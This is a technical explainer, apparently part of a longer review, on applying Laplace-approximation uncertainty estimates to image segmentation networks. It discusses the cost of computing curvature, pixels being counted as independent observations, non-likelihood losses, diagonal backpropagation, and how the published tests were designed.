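For the coin with 8 heads in 10 tosses, the output is the log-odds w, and the new minimum is at p = (8 + δ)/10. With δ = 0.1, w rises from 1.386 to 1.450, which gives a variance of 0.637, close to the Laplace value of 0.625. With δ = 1, the variance estimate rises to 0.81, so δ has to be small.

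But δ can't be too small, because dividing by it also magnifies any error in the optimization. If δ is 0.01 and the variance is 1, the output should move by only 0.01. If the network hadn't quite finished training, its output could easily drift further than that from additional training alone. The method also implicitly uses the exact Hessian, not the GGN, so it needs a true minimum. Negative curvature can make the estimated variance negative, and the published algorithm takes the absolute value, which hides the problem.

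The method stores only two copies of the network, but each output needs its own training run, which would mean 524,288 runs for one segmented image with two classes. McInerney and Kallus therefore also propose a version with a single extra run that rewards the *average* output over a set of inputs. The change in the output at each input then supposedly gives that output's variance.

By the same derivation, though, that change gives the average covariance between the output at x and the outputs at all the inputs in the set. If two outputs are independent and each has a variance of 4, the single run gives 2 for both. If they always move in opposite directions, it gives zero. McInerney and Kallus suggest several variants, including one that accounts for each output's sign, and report that their methods perform about as well as exact and approximate Hessians. For segmentation, the average would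 include pixels whose outputs have many different covariances, so a pixel's result could be far from its own variance.

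## Why is segmentation harder than classification?

A segmentation network has thousands of outputs per image, which makes its exact curvature and predictive variances very slow to compute. Random sampling avoids much of this difficulty. The loss function causes other problems that more memory and computing time would not fix. The usual loss treats every pixel as an independent observation, so it overstates how well the data determine the weights. Some popular segmentation losses do not correspond to a probability model at all. Skip connections and batch normalization also add obstacles, mostly in software.

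### One output per pixel

A network that separates an object from its background can have a single output per pixel, the log-odds that the pixel belongs to the object. It then has 4,096 outputs for a 64 × 64 mask and 65,536 for a 256 × 256 mask, while a CIFAR-10 classifier has 10.

Computing the exact diagonal of the GGN requires a separate backward pass for each output, because the derivatives must be squared before they are added. In segmentation, the number of passes and the time per pass both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so the total time grows with the square of the number of pixels. Going from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256 multiplies the pixels by 16 and the time by 256. At the larger size, the exact diagonal takes the same number of backward passes as 65,536 epochs of training, compared with 10 epochs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

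Software can instead handle all the outputs in one backward pass, but the memory needed then grows with the square of the number of values in a layer. *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (Miani, Warburg and colleagues, 2022) describes this method. The backward pass carries a matrix M, which holds the curvature of the loss with respect to every pair of values in the current layer. At the output, M is the matrix A from the GGN. At each earlier layer, M becomes KᵀMK, where K is the Jacobian of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs.

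With one output per pixel, M starts out diagonal because each term of the loss involves only one pixel. But two neighbouring values that feed into the same 3 × 3 convolution affect some of the same outputs, so M gains an off-diagonal entry for that pair. Each further convolution links values that are farther apart.

M has a row for every channel at every pixel. A standard U-Net has 64 channels at full resolution, so for a 256 × 256 image one layer holds 4.2 million values, and M would take up 70 terabytes. Even for a 64 × 64 image, it would take up 275 gigabytes.

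Miani, Warburg and colleagues ran out of memory on an 11-gigabyte graphics card when they computed the exact diagonal for a five-layer convolutional network on images of about 36 × 36 pixels with three channels. Zepf, Wanna and colleagues (2023) put the practical limit at 28 × 28 pixels in *Laplacian Segmentation Networks*. Both groups use diagonal backpropagation, which keeps only M's diagonal after each layer, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

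Another way to avoid the square is to estimate the diagonal by sampling. *BackPACK* (Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig, 2019) sends one random vector back through the network per image instead of one vector per output. For segmentation, this means drawing a random label for every pixel from the network's predicted probabilities, computing the gradient of the image's loss with those labels, and squaring it. The products between different pixels average to zero because the random labels are independent.

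The estimate from one image has a standard deviation of about 141% of the true value. Averaging over 1,000 images that contribute equally reduces this to about 4.5%, which is probably small compared with the error from ignoring the off-diagonal entries. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig found that computing the exact diagonal was about a hundred times slower than sampling it. The two worked about equally well for training a CIFAR-10 classifier, though that doesn't test the quality of the uncertainties. Sampling also works for KFAC. So only an exact answer requires computation that grows with the square of the number of pixels, and an approximate one can require much less.

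### A variance for every pixel

Linearized prediction has a similar problem, because each pixel's variance needs its own row of the Jacobian. Each row has one entry per weight and takes one backward pass to compute. At 10 milliseconds per pass, a 256 × 256 image would take 11 minutes. Storing all the rows for a standard U-Net would take 8.1 terabytes, although software can discard each row after using it. Drawing weight samples, as Antorán and colleagues do, avoids computing the rows.

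The full covariance matrix of the outputs has 65,536² ≈ 4.3 billion entries, which take up about 17 gigabytes. With 20 outputs per pixel, one for each class, it would take up 6.9 terabytes. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) has the same problem when it models ambiguity in the labels, and describes a full covariance as infeasible for all but very small images.

A map of per-pixel uncertainty needs only the diagonal of this covariance matrix, but the uncertainty of a tumour's area also depends on the covariances between pixels. Suppose the predicted tumour probability at each of 1,000 boundary pixels has a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of the expected area is then 9.5 pixels if these probabilities vary independently, but 300 pixels if they are perfectly correlated.

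A last-layer approximation removes nearly all of this computation. The last layer of a U-Net is usually a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same weights to each pixel's features separately. With 64 features and a bias, it has 65 weights. A pixel's row of the Jacobian is its features followed by a 1, so it needs no backward pass. The 65,536 rows take 17 megabytes, and together with a 65 × 65 matrix they determine the whole output covariance. However, treating pixels as independent has its clearest effect in the last layer.

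### Pixels are not independent observations

The cross-entropy of a mask sums one term per pixel. This sum is a log-likelihood only if the pixel labels are independent given the image and the weights. Eschenhagen and colleagues compare a loss with one term per position to having that many independent examples. By this count, a thousand 256 × 256 images provide 65.5 million observations.

This assumption breaks because the labels of neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, not because the pixels look alike. Suppose a lesion is a circle with a radius of 50 pixels, and an annotator traces it with a radius of 52. That one decision changes about 640 labels. Treating them as separate evidence counts the same decision about 640 times, like copying the coin tosses in the earlier example.

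To calculate how narrow the last layer's posterior becomes, we can multiply each training pixel's variance in log-odds by p(1 − p) and add up the products. The total equals the sum of hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ) from the evidence calculation, so it can't exceed the number of weights. With 65 weights and 65.5 million pixels, the average product per pixel is at most about one in a million.

The table shows what this means if the network gives every training pixel a probability of 0.9 and the prior is weak. The rows differ only in the assumed number of independent observations per image.

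| Independent observations per image | Typical standard deviation of the log-odds | 95% range for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.0033 | 0.899 to 0.901 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.884 to 0.914 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 to 0.98 |

The usual loss corresponds to the top row, where the Laplace approximation adds almost nothing to the trained network's own probabilities.

An unfamiliar pixel could still get a larger variance if its features point in a direction where the training loss is flat. But the number of observations also affects the variance in flat directions. With 65.5 million observations, a weight decay of 0.0001 on the averaged loss corresponds to λ = 6,554, so the variance in a flat direction is only 0.00015. With 100 observations per image, λ would be 10 and the variance 0.1.

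The bound is much looser for the whole network. With the 31 million weights of a standard U-Net, the average could be as high as 0.47, so the posterior need not be narrow. But counting too many observations still makes it too narrow in every direction that the data determine well.

Replacing KFAC-expand with a more exact curvature matrix doesn't solve this. Even the exact GGN counts every pixel in full, because the assumption is built into the usual loss.

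This argument comes from the formula, not from an experiment. In the closest experiment, Zepf and colleagues compared networks trained with and without correlations between pixels. The networks trained with correlations were better at placing uncertainty on corrupted parts of an image. However, the researchers computed the curvature from the independent-pixel loss in both cases, so the improvement must come from differences in the trained networks, not from a corrected count.

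Correlated data can still give a good estimate of a distribution. *Posterior-Variance-Based Error Quantification for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022) reports that pooling all the pixels of an image did no visible harm when estimating the distribution of reconstruction errors. This is consistent with the argument, because correlation causes harm when a method uses the number of pixels to calculate how *precise* an estimate is, as the Laplace approximation does.

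In practice, other errors may hide the overcounting. Ignoring covariances between weights can make some variances far too large, and people often retune λ. One could test for overcounting directly by refitting the last layer on many random samples of the training images and comparing the spread of its predictions with the Laplace variance. This would be quick because the last layer has only 65 weights to refit.

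### Correcting the count

One correction is to estimate an effective sample size. If n observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. *ENGRAM* (2026), a paper on video models, derives this formula and notes that it approaches 1/ρ as n grows. For the 65,536 pixels of one image, a correlation of only 0.01 leaves about 100 effective observations.

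A correlation that small is easy to miss between two pixels, but it makes error rates vary much more between images. Suppose a network is wrong about 10% of pixels on average. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the error rate across images would be 0.12 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.01, it would be 3 percentage points. The variation in error rates between validation images therefore gives a rough estimate of ρ.

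That estimate applies to the bias, which affects all pixels equally. Other weights need their own estimates because they depend on features that vary across the image. The correlation is probably also higher along boundaries than inside large uniform regions.

Tempering is a simpler way to apply such a correction. It raises the likelihood to a power T between 0 and 1, which multiplies the data's curvature by T. If each image has 100 effective observations, T is about 1/656. The prior precision λ has to shrink by the same factor, or the trained weights will no longer be the MAP estimate. The covariance then becomes about 656 times larger and the standard deviations about 26 times larger. T can also be tuned on validation data, but then it may compensate for unrelated errors in the approximation. A single T also can't correct different weights by different amounts.

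Averaging the loss over the pixels of each image and then summing over images is an extreme form of tempering. It counts each image as one observation, as in the bottom row of the table, which would be right only if all the errors in an image were perfectly correlated.

A more principled solution is to use a likelihood that includes the correlations. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* puts a Gaussian distribution over the log-odds of the whole mask, with a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal as the covariance so that it is small enough to store. The likelihood then has to be estimated by sampling, and Zepf and colleagues found no fast curvature method that supported this loss. They went back to the independent-pixel loss to compute the curvature, which brings back the overcounting even though the network learned the correlations.

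### Losses that are not likelihoods

Many segmentation networks are trained to maximize overlap with the correct mask instead of the probability of each label. A common choice is the Dice loss, which for one image is

1 − 2 Σ pₛyₛ / (Σ pₛ + Σ yₛ)

where pₛ is the predicted probability that pixel s belongs to the object, and yₛ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Kornia's *Semantic segmentation* documentation, for an image-processing library, lists this alongside the Tversky and Lovász losses, which also reward overlap.

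The Dice loss is not a sum over pixels, because every pixel affects the denominator. It isn't the negative log-likelihood of the whole mask either. That would require exp(−loss) to sum to 1 over all 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible masks, whatever the weights. The missing normalizing factor depends on the weights, so including it would move the minimum.

The scale of the Dice loss is also arbitrary. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so treating it as a negative log-likelihood would make a perfect mask only 2.7 times as probable as a completely wrong one. Multiplying both the loss and the weight decay by 10 leaves the trained weights the same but makes their Laplace variances ten times smaller.

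A general fix is to replace the likelihood with exp(−βL), where L can be any loss. Generalized Bayesian inference multiplies this by the prior to give a Gibbs posterior. This posterior favours weights with a low loss, but the data no longer determine its width. The width depends on β, which must be chosen another way, for example by checking calibration on validation images.

The Gaussian step can still fail because the Dice loss isn't convex in the network's outputs. For an image with a single pixel that belongs to the object, the loss is (1 − p)/(1 + p), where p is the predicted probability for that pixel. Its curvature with respect to the log-odds is negative whenever p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.1 it is −0.095. The GGN, which was meant to avoid negative eigenvalues, can therefore still have them.

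Curvature computed from the cross-entropy is never negative, but weights that minimize the Dice loss don't generally minimize the cross-entropy. For a last-layer approximation, one solution is to retrain only the last layer with cross-entropy before computing the curvature. This is ordinary logistic regression, so any local minimum is also a global one. Retraining restores a proper likelihood for the last layer, but the likelihood still assumes that pixels are independent, and the masks may get worse.

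Going back to plain cross-entropy for the whole network may not work when the object is small. Zepf and colleagues trained networks to outline skin lesions on images with about eight background pixels for every lesion pixel. Their score was the area shared by the predicted and correct masks divided by the area covered by either. With plain cross-entropy, the score was practically zero for every network that treated pixels as independent. Multiplying the loss on lesion pixels by four raised it to between 0.64 and 0.74.

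But this weighting counts each lesion pixel as four observations. In parameter directions that only those pixels determine, it halves the posterior standard deviation without adding any data. Counting each pixel once would require removing the weights, but the trained network would then no longer be at a minimum of the loss.

The focal loss, which Kornia describes as a cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy pixels, has a milder version of the problem. It is a sum over pixels, but for each pixel, exp(−loss) doesn't add up to 1 over the classes. In its common form, with two classes at a probability of 0.5 each, the total is 1.68. It can still be normalized, because each pixel has only a few possible labels.

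### Architecture and software

A U-Net's skip connections copy early feature maps and attach them to later ones, so an early value can affect the output by two routes. An exact method must add the derivatives from both routes before squaring, so it has to track the interaction between them.

The first release of BackPACK supported only networks that are a plain sequence of layers, which excluded the U-Net because it has skip connections. In a master's thesis at Tübingen, Schäfer later extended BackPACK to a standard set of residual networks, which also have skip connections. Zepf and colleagues added the U-Net's type of skip connection to another library, StochMan, for diagonal backpropagation. Diagonal backpropagation requires a separate rule for every type of layer, so upsampling layers, which restore the image's resolution, also need their own code.

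Batch normalization rescales each channel by its mean and variance over the current batch of images. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the others in its batch, and the loss no longer splits into one term per image. Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig describe computing one image's contribution to the GGN as prohibitive in that case. Using the fixed averages that the network uses after training removes this dependence, because the layer then only shifts and rescales its inputs. But training minimized the loss with the batch averages, so the gradient may not be zero with the fixed ones.

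These obstacles mainly affect the diagonal and KFAC forms. Ordinary automatic differentiation can multiply the full GGN by a vector for a network with any of these layers, as long as batch normalization uses fixed averages.

Ready-made Laplace software is designed mainly for classification and regression. The documentation of Laplace, the library that Daxberger and colleagues released, names these two likelihoods. In April 2024, one of the library's developers opened a GitHub request for its diagonal and full forms to handle outputs with more than two axes. Segmentation outputs have four axes (image, class, height and width). The wrapper in TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.post_processing.laplace* also accepts only classification or regression, and uses KFAC on the last layer by default.

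If the last layer is a 1 × 1 convolution, users can work around this by treating each pixel's features as a separate training example. This gives an ordinary classification dataset with 65.5 million rows, so it is easy to forget that they come from only 1,000 images.

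## How has the method been adapted to segmentation networks?

Laplacian Segmentation Networks combine a network that models ambiguity in the labels with a diagonal Laplace approximation over most of its weights. They use diagonal backpropagation, which is about as fast as an ordinary backward pass but can be very inaccurate for convolutions. More recent designs avoid most of the computation by applying the approximation only to a small part of a large pretrained network. Researchers in object detection and tomography have also developed practical ways to linearize networks with many outputs.

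### A distribution over whole masks

Laplacian Segmentation Networks build on the stochastic segmentation network, which predicts a Gaussian over the log-odds of all the pixels together. With one output per pixel, the log-odds for an image x have the distribution

N(μ(x), D(x) + P(x)ᵀP(x)).

The network computes all three parts from the image. The diagonal matrix D gives each pixel its own independent noise. P has one column per pixel and only a few rows, and each row is a pattern of log-odds that rise or fall together. For example, one row might cover the edge of a tumour, so that one random number moves the whole edge outwards or inwards. With ten rows, the network outputs 12 numbers per pixel, or 786,432 for a 256 × 256 image, while the full covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries.

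The training loss draws M sets of log-odds from this Gaussian and averages the probability that each gives to the whole correct mask y:

−log (1/M) Σₘ Πₛ p(yₛ | ηₛ⁽ᵐ⁾)

where ηₛ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the log-odds of pixel s in draw m. The pixels are independent only once the log-odds are known, so the model can still learn that their labels tend to change together.

*Stochastic Segmentation Networks* demonstrates this on a line of 21 pixels, where the middle seven are either all on or all off, with equal probability. The best possible log-likelihood is log ½ ≈ −0.69. A model that treats the seven pixels as independent can reach at most 7 log ½ ≈ −4.85. In the experiment, the model with P scored −0.93, and a model with only the diagonal D scored −4.87.

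The diagonal model couldn't have done better, because independent noise only changes each pixel's probability, and an ordinary network can output that probability directly. In an earlier example, log-odds of 2 with a variance of 4 gave the same probability as log-odds of 1.25 with no variance. Both fit the training labels equally well, so the variances in D mean little unless the model also includes P.

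### From the trained network to a Laplace approximation

Zepf and colleagues train a stochastic segmentation network with a U-Net as its main body, followed by separate single convolutions that compute the mean μ, D and P. No fast method could compute the curvature of the sampled loss, so they leave the weights that compute D and P out of the approximation and calculate the curvature as if the variance were zero. All M draws then equal μ, and the loss reduces to the binary cross-entropy.

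For each new image, they sample 50 weight vectors from the resulting Gaussian and run the network with each. Each sampled network predicts a distribution of log-odds, from which they draw 20 samples. The spread within one network's samples represents ambiguity in the labels, and the differences between networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

This shortcut keeps the weights that compute D and P fixed, so it ignores uncertainty about how those weights turn features into ambiguity. The predicted D and P still vary somewhat between samples, because their inputs come from the main body of the network. The Gaussian is also centred on weights that minimize a different loss. Suppose 78% of the labels in some group of pixels are positive, and the network has learned log-odds with mean 2 and variance 4, which fits this frequency. With the variance set to zero, the predicted probability is 0.88,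 so the cross-entropy still has a slope of 0.10 per pixel.

The curvature can be wrong by much more than that. Suppose 100 pixels along a lesion's edge have a mean log-odds of 2 and share one random shift with variance 4. The curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to their common mean is 100 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 10.5. But even if the labels revealed the shifted log-odds exactly, they would provide only one draw from a distribution with variance 4, for a precision of 0.25. The Laplace variance from this image is therefore at least 42 times too small.

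Zepf and colleagues also assume a flat prior (λ = 0). With a diagonal matrix, each weight's variance is then the inverse of its curvature, so a curvature of 0.0001 gives a standard deviation of 100. A weight that only feeds inactive units would have infinite variance. An implementation needs a positive λ or some other limit for such weights, but the published formulas don't include one.

### Measuring disagreement between the sampled networks

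Zepf and colleagues compare several measures of epistemic uncertainty. Pixel variance is the variance of a pixel's predicted probability across the sampled networks, using only each network's mean μ. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks give a pixel probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both networks give 0.5, the entropy of the average is still 0.69, but the mutual information is zero because their predictions are the same.

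The third measure, expected pairwise KL divergence, compares the predicted distributions of log-odds for every pair of sampled networks. It gives one number for the whole image without a rule for combining pixels. However, it also depends on the predicted ambiguity. If two networks' mean log-odds for a pixel differ by 1, the divergence is 0.125 when both have a variance of 4, and 12.5 when both have a variance of 0.04. A high value can therefore result from low predicted ambiguity rather than greater disagreement between the networks.

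### Diagonal backpropagation

Miani, Warburg and colleagues introduced diagonal backpropagation for autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. It keeps only the diagonal of the matrix M from the previous section. For a network with one output per pixel, M starts with p(1 − p) for each pixel. At each layer, the algorithm does two calculations:

1. It computes the diagonal of JᵀMJ, where J is the Jacobian of the layer's outputs with respect to its weights. This is the layer's part of the approximate GGN diagonal.
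2. It replaces M with the diagonal of KᵀMK, where K is the Jacobian of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, and moves to the previous layer.

Keeping the whole of KᵀMK in the second step would give the exact diagonal. With only the diagonal, the second step for a convolution is another convolution with the original kernel's entries squared, so memory and computation are proportional to the number of pixels. In the previous section's example, a layer with 4.2 million values needs 17 megabytes for M instead of 70 terabytes.

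A small example shows what the approximation changes. It has two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, and two outputs, h₁ + h₂ and h₂, each with a loss curvature of 1. The full matrix M for the hidden values has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). One weight changes the hidden values in the direction (1, 1), raising both equally. Another changes them in the direction (1, −1), raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount.

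The first weight changes the two outputs by 2 and 1, so its exact curvature is 2² + 1² = 5. The second changes them by 0 and −1, so its curvature is 1. Diagonal backpropagation drops the off-diagonal entries of M and gives both weights a curvature of 1 + 2 = 3, even though the outputs are much more sensitive to the first weight.

A weight can affect an output by many paths through the network. The exact method adds up the effects along all the paths to an output and then squares the total, while diagonal backpropagation squares the effect of each path and then adds the squares. The diagonal result is too small if the effects mostly reinforce each other and too large if they mostly cancel. It is right on average if the signs of the effects are random, but training does not ensure that they are random.

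### The rule for skip connections

Zepf and colleagues extended the algorithm to the U-Net's skip connections. A skip connection takes a value x and passes on both x and g(x), where g is the part of the network it skips. They show in their supplement that the curvature for x is the curvature passed back through g plus the curvature for the copy of x that skips g. The same rule works for skip connections nested inside g, as in a U-Net.

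This rule is exact only if M is diagonal, because it ignores the interaction between the two routes. If g(x) = 2x and the next layer adds g(x) and x, the output is 3x and the exact curvature is 9, but the rule gives 2² + 1² = 5. If g(x) = −x, the two routes cancel and the exact curvature is 0, but the rule gives 2.

### Does it preserve the trace?

Zepf and colleagues call the approximation trace-preserving, meaning that its diagonal entries have the correct sum even if individual entries are wrong. That holds in the two-weight example, since 5 + 1 = 3 + 3. In their supplement, they prove the rule for skip connections and the memory saving, but not trace preservation, which doesn't hold in general.

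The trace of JᵀMJ equals the trace of MJJᵀ, which is calculated by multiplying each entry of M by the matching entry of JJᵀ and adding the products. Dropping the off-diagonal entries of M is therefore guaranteed to preserve the trace only if JJᵀ is diagonal. In the example, J has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so JJᵀ has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

JJᵀ is also diagonal in a fully connected layer, because each weight feeds only one output of the layer. But the algorithm's second step requires KKᵀ to be diagonal too. In this case K is the layer's weight matrix, so its rows would have to be perpendicular to one another, which training doesn't generally ensure. The resulting errors carry over to all earlier layers.

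In a convolution, even JJᵀ is usually not diagonal. The same weights act at every position, so the entry of JJᵀ that links two positions in the same output channel is the dot product of the two input patches. If the convolution follows a ReLU, its inputs are zero or positive, so this dot product is zero only when no entry is positive in both patches.

An example shows how large the error can be. Every pixel in an image has the value 1, one shared weight multiplies every pixel, a fixed 3 × 3 kernel is applied to the result, and the loss curvature is 1 at each output. If all nine entries of the kernel are 1, as in a blur, each output away from the image's edges changes by 9 when the weight changes by 1. The exact curvature there is 81 per pixel, but diagonal backpropagation gives 9, which makes the variance nine times too large. If the kernel has 8 in the centre and −1 around it, as in an edge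 detector, these outputs don't change when the weight changes. The exact curvature is then 0, but diagonal backpropagation gives 72.

The problem doesn't affect every layer. If a binary U-Net ends in a 1 × 1 convolution, the entries for its last two convolutions are exact, but most of the weights are in earlier layers. Those entries are exact because the backward calculation doesn't link different positions until it has passed through a 3 × 3 convolution.

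The main evidence that the approximation is harmless comes from Miani, Warburg and colleagues, who used it on an autoencoder for handwritten digits. The negative log-likelihood was 232 with diagonal backpropagation and 283 with the exact diagonal, a difference well within the experimental error. But this autoencoder had only fully connected layers, so the result is weak evidence about convolutional layers. Estimating the diagonal with random labels, as described in the previous section, would avoid the bias of diagonal backpropagation.

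In the same experiment, when the Laplace approximation was added after training, averaging many sampled autoencoders gave good reconstructions, but individual samples reconstructed poorly. Miani, Warburg and colleagues then updated the Gaussian throughout training and used a network sampled from it at each step. This steered training towards weights whose neighbours also reconstruct well, and the negative log-likelihood fell to about 26 with either diagonal. Laplacian Segmentation Networks use the simpler version, fitting the Gaussian after training.

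### Using a pretrained network

A more recent approach freezes most of a large pretrained network and applies the Laplace approximation only to the part that produces the mask. *L-FUSION* (Müller, Wright and colleagues, 2025) does this for fetal ultrasound. A frozen model, pretrained on ultrasound images of many organs, turns each scan into features. A small segmentation head, designed like a Laplacian Segmentation Network, turns those features into a mask. The researchers compute curvature only for the head, using diagonal backpropagation. They added batch normalization and three-dimensional layers to the software so it could also handle ultrasound clips.

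For the heart scans, they train the head only on healthy anatomy, hoping it will be uncertain about abnormalities. A separate network with dropout, which randomly switches off units, gives a second estimate of uncertainty. The final uncertainty map can be the variance of the log-odds multiplied by their entropy, so it doesn't come from the Laplace approximation alone.

Müller and colleagues offer a theorem to justify freezing the encoder. It states that the encoder's features are sufficient for estimating uncertainty if they preserve all the image's information about the mask. In the proof, they argue that this condition holds because the encoder is deterministic, but that doesn't follow. An encoder that gave every image the same features would also be deterministic, and its features would contain no information about the mask.

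The design shares the main weakness of last-layer Laplace, because an encoder that preserves everything relevant in healthy scans might still lose the signs of a defect absent from its training data. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a related result in which dropout on the last layer alone improved on the trained network's own probabilities, but recovered only part of the benefit of using dropout throughout the network.

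In *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation*, Brouwers, Xing and Timans (2025) apply a diagonal Laplace approximation to just the final linear layer of SAM 2, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever object the user marks with a click or a box. They sample weights for that layer, average the resulting probabilities and use the entropy of the average as the uncertainty. The frozen encoder runs only once per image, so sampling adds little computation. But the entropy of the average includes aleatoric uncertainty, so it would be high at a blurred edge even if all the samples agreed.

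They fit the curvature on a subset of SAM 2's original training images, which is convenient but changes what the posterior means. If the subset contains 1% of the images and the code doesn't rescale the result, the curvature is about 100 times too small, which makes the variances up to 100 times too large, depending on λ. This could happen to partly offset the error from treating pixels as independent.

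Other recent segmentation papers use different methods. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) replaces SAM 2's mask decoder with one that learns distributions over its image and mask features during training. This gives a variance for each pixel without sampling, but the new decoder has to be trained. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 19 combinations of methods. It cites Laplacian Segmentation Networks but doesn't test a Laplace approximation. It covers ensembles, dropout and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected late in training and so doesn't require computing curvature.

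### Image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Like segmentation networks, they have an output for every pixel. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) apply a diagonal Laplace approximation to the last layer of the network that removes the noise. To assess a generated image, they sample five sets of weights and use each to generate another image from the same starting noise. If the five images differ a lot, the original is more likely to be poor.

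Comparing the images pixel by pixel was uninformative, because two images can look almost identical and still differ at many pixels. Jazbec and colleagues instead pass each image through CLIP, a pretrained network that extracts features related to an image's content, and measure how much those features vary. Pixel comparisons have a milder version of the same problem in segmentation, where a small shift in a lesion's outline changes many pixels but hardly affects its area. A summary such as the area may therefore be more useful than an average over pixels.

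An earlier method, BayesDiff, samples new weights at every step and tracks the variance of each pixel as the noise is removed. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) uses it to generate contrast-enhanced CT scans from ordinary ones, with a Laplace approximation fitted on 2,244 pairs of image slices. *Active Learning for Channel Knowledge Map Construction via Bayesian Inference Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the epistemic uncertainty of a generated map to choose where to take new measurements, which requires separating it from aleatoric uncertainty.

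### Linearizing with forward passes

Laplacian Segmentation Networks and the earlier last-layer designs both sample weights and run the network with them. This risks the underfitting described earlier if the Gaussian covers many layers. A linearized prediction avoids that, but it usually takes one backward pass per output. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, with a driving system that outputs nine numbers for each detected object, including its position, size and velocity. A scene with 100 objects would need 900 backward passes.

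Their solution is to sample a weight change v from the Laplace approximation, shrink it by a small factor ε, and run the network forwards. They then compute

(f(x, ŵ + εv) − f(x, ŵ)) / ε

which is close to J(x)v, the change in the linearized network's outputs. The variance of this quantity over k samples estimates the linearized variance of every output. The method takes k + 1 forward passes however many objects there are, so it would suit segmentation too.

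Shrinking the step reduces the error, as the two-weight network from earlier sections shows. A step of one standard deviation in its flat direction changed the output by −5, although the linearized change is zero. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives −0.05. A smaller ε reduces this error further, until rounding errors dominate. The exact Jacobian–vector products described earlier also take about one forward pass each and need no ε, but they require software support for every layer.

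Zhang and colleagues use KFAC for the covariance. They compute the empirical Fisher, treating it as equivalent to the GGN, but the empirical Fisher is unreliable for well-fitted networks, as explained earlier.

### Tomographic reconstruction

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Computed Tomography with a Linearised Deep Image Prior*, Antorán, Barbano and colleagues (2022) apply linearized Laplace to a U-Net that reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements. They train the network on only one scan, until its output matches the measurements. Linearizing then adds an error bar to each pixel. Their largest example is a 501 × 501 image of a walnut.

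As in the sampling method described earlier, the size of the calculation depends on the number of measurements instead of the number of weights. This helps in tomography, where one scan provides relatively few measurements, but a segmentation dataset can easily have more labels than the network has weights.

Their treatment of the prior could be more useful for segmentation. Training penalizes total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. The second derivative of an absolute value is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, so the penalty would add nothing to the curvature that a Laplace approximation uses. The same would happen with a segmentation network trained with this penalty to produce smooth masks.

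Antorán and colleagues replace the penalty with a Gaussian prior that correlates nearby pixels. The correlation between two pixels at distance d is exp(−d/ℓ), and increasing ℓ from 1 to 10 pixels reduces the expected total variation by about 61%. They then build a similar prior for the network's weights and choose ℓ using the evidence and a preference for low total variation. In directions that the measurements don't determine, the uncertainty therefore reflects an assumption about images instead of an arbitrary λ.

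## How good are the resulting uncertainties in segmentation?

The evidence is thin and mixed. In the original tests, Laplacian Segmentation Networks detected unfamiliar skin and prostate images better than ensembles or dropout did, but dropout was better on brain scans. When another group tested the same kind of network on fetal ultrasound, it did little better than guessing on still images. The main segmentation benchmarks don't include Laplace approximations, and nobody seems to have published a calibration error for a Laplace approximation's pixel probabilities.

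### The original tests

Zepf and colleagues compared nine models built on the same small U-Net, which has roughly half a million weights. Each model combined one of three treatments of label ambiguity with one of three sources of epistemic uncertainty. The three treatments were to ignore the ambiguity, to predict a Gaussian over the log-odds with correlations between pixels, or to predict one without them. Epistemic uncertainty came from an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation with 50 weight samples.

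They trained the models to outline skin lesions in photographs, and prostates and brain tumours in MRI scans. The unfamiliar skin images were 1,565 crops of healthy skin, 723 pictures of healthy skin from social networks and 1,570 smartphone photos of lesions. They made unfamiliar scans by adding common MRI artefacts, such as ghosting, where faint copies of the anatomy appear. Each model gave every image an uncertainty score, and the AUROC measured how well the scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

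Laplace models had the highest AUROC on the prostate and skin data when the score was pixel variance or expected pairwise KL divergence. On the brain scans, they ranked below dropout. The paper plots these results but does not give the numbers, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

A second test measured uncertainty by pairwise divergence alone and compared the average on each altered or foreign test set with the average on familiar images. For the Laplace model with correlated log-odds, the average was at least 5% higher on nine of the eleven sets and at least 10% higher on eight. For the matching ensemble, it was at least 5% higher on eight sets and at least 10% higher on seven.

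The other two sets contained motion artefacts. Uncertainty should not have risen on these images, because Zepf and colleagues had added random motion to the training images and a good model should have treated it as familiar. By their criterion, this Laplace model failed to do so on both the prostate and the brain scans. Only two of the twelve results passed, across six models and two kinds of scan. If the AUROC also counted motion images as unfamiliar, handling them correctly would have lowered a model's score.

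The skin test has a different weakness. Two of its three unfamiliar image sets contain no lesions, so the correct mask is empty. A network that confidently outlined nothing would be right, but the test would penalize its low uncertainty. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) avoids this by comparing two versions of the same street scene, one with an added object of an unknown class.

### From many pixels to one score

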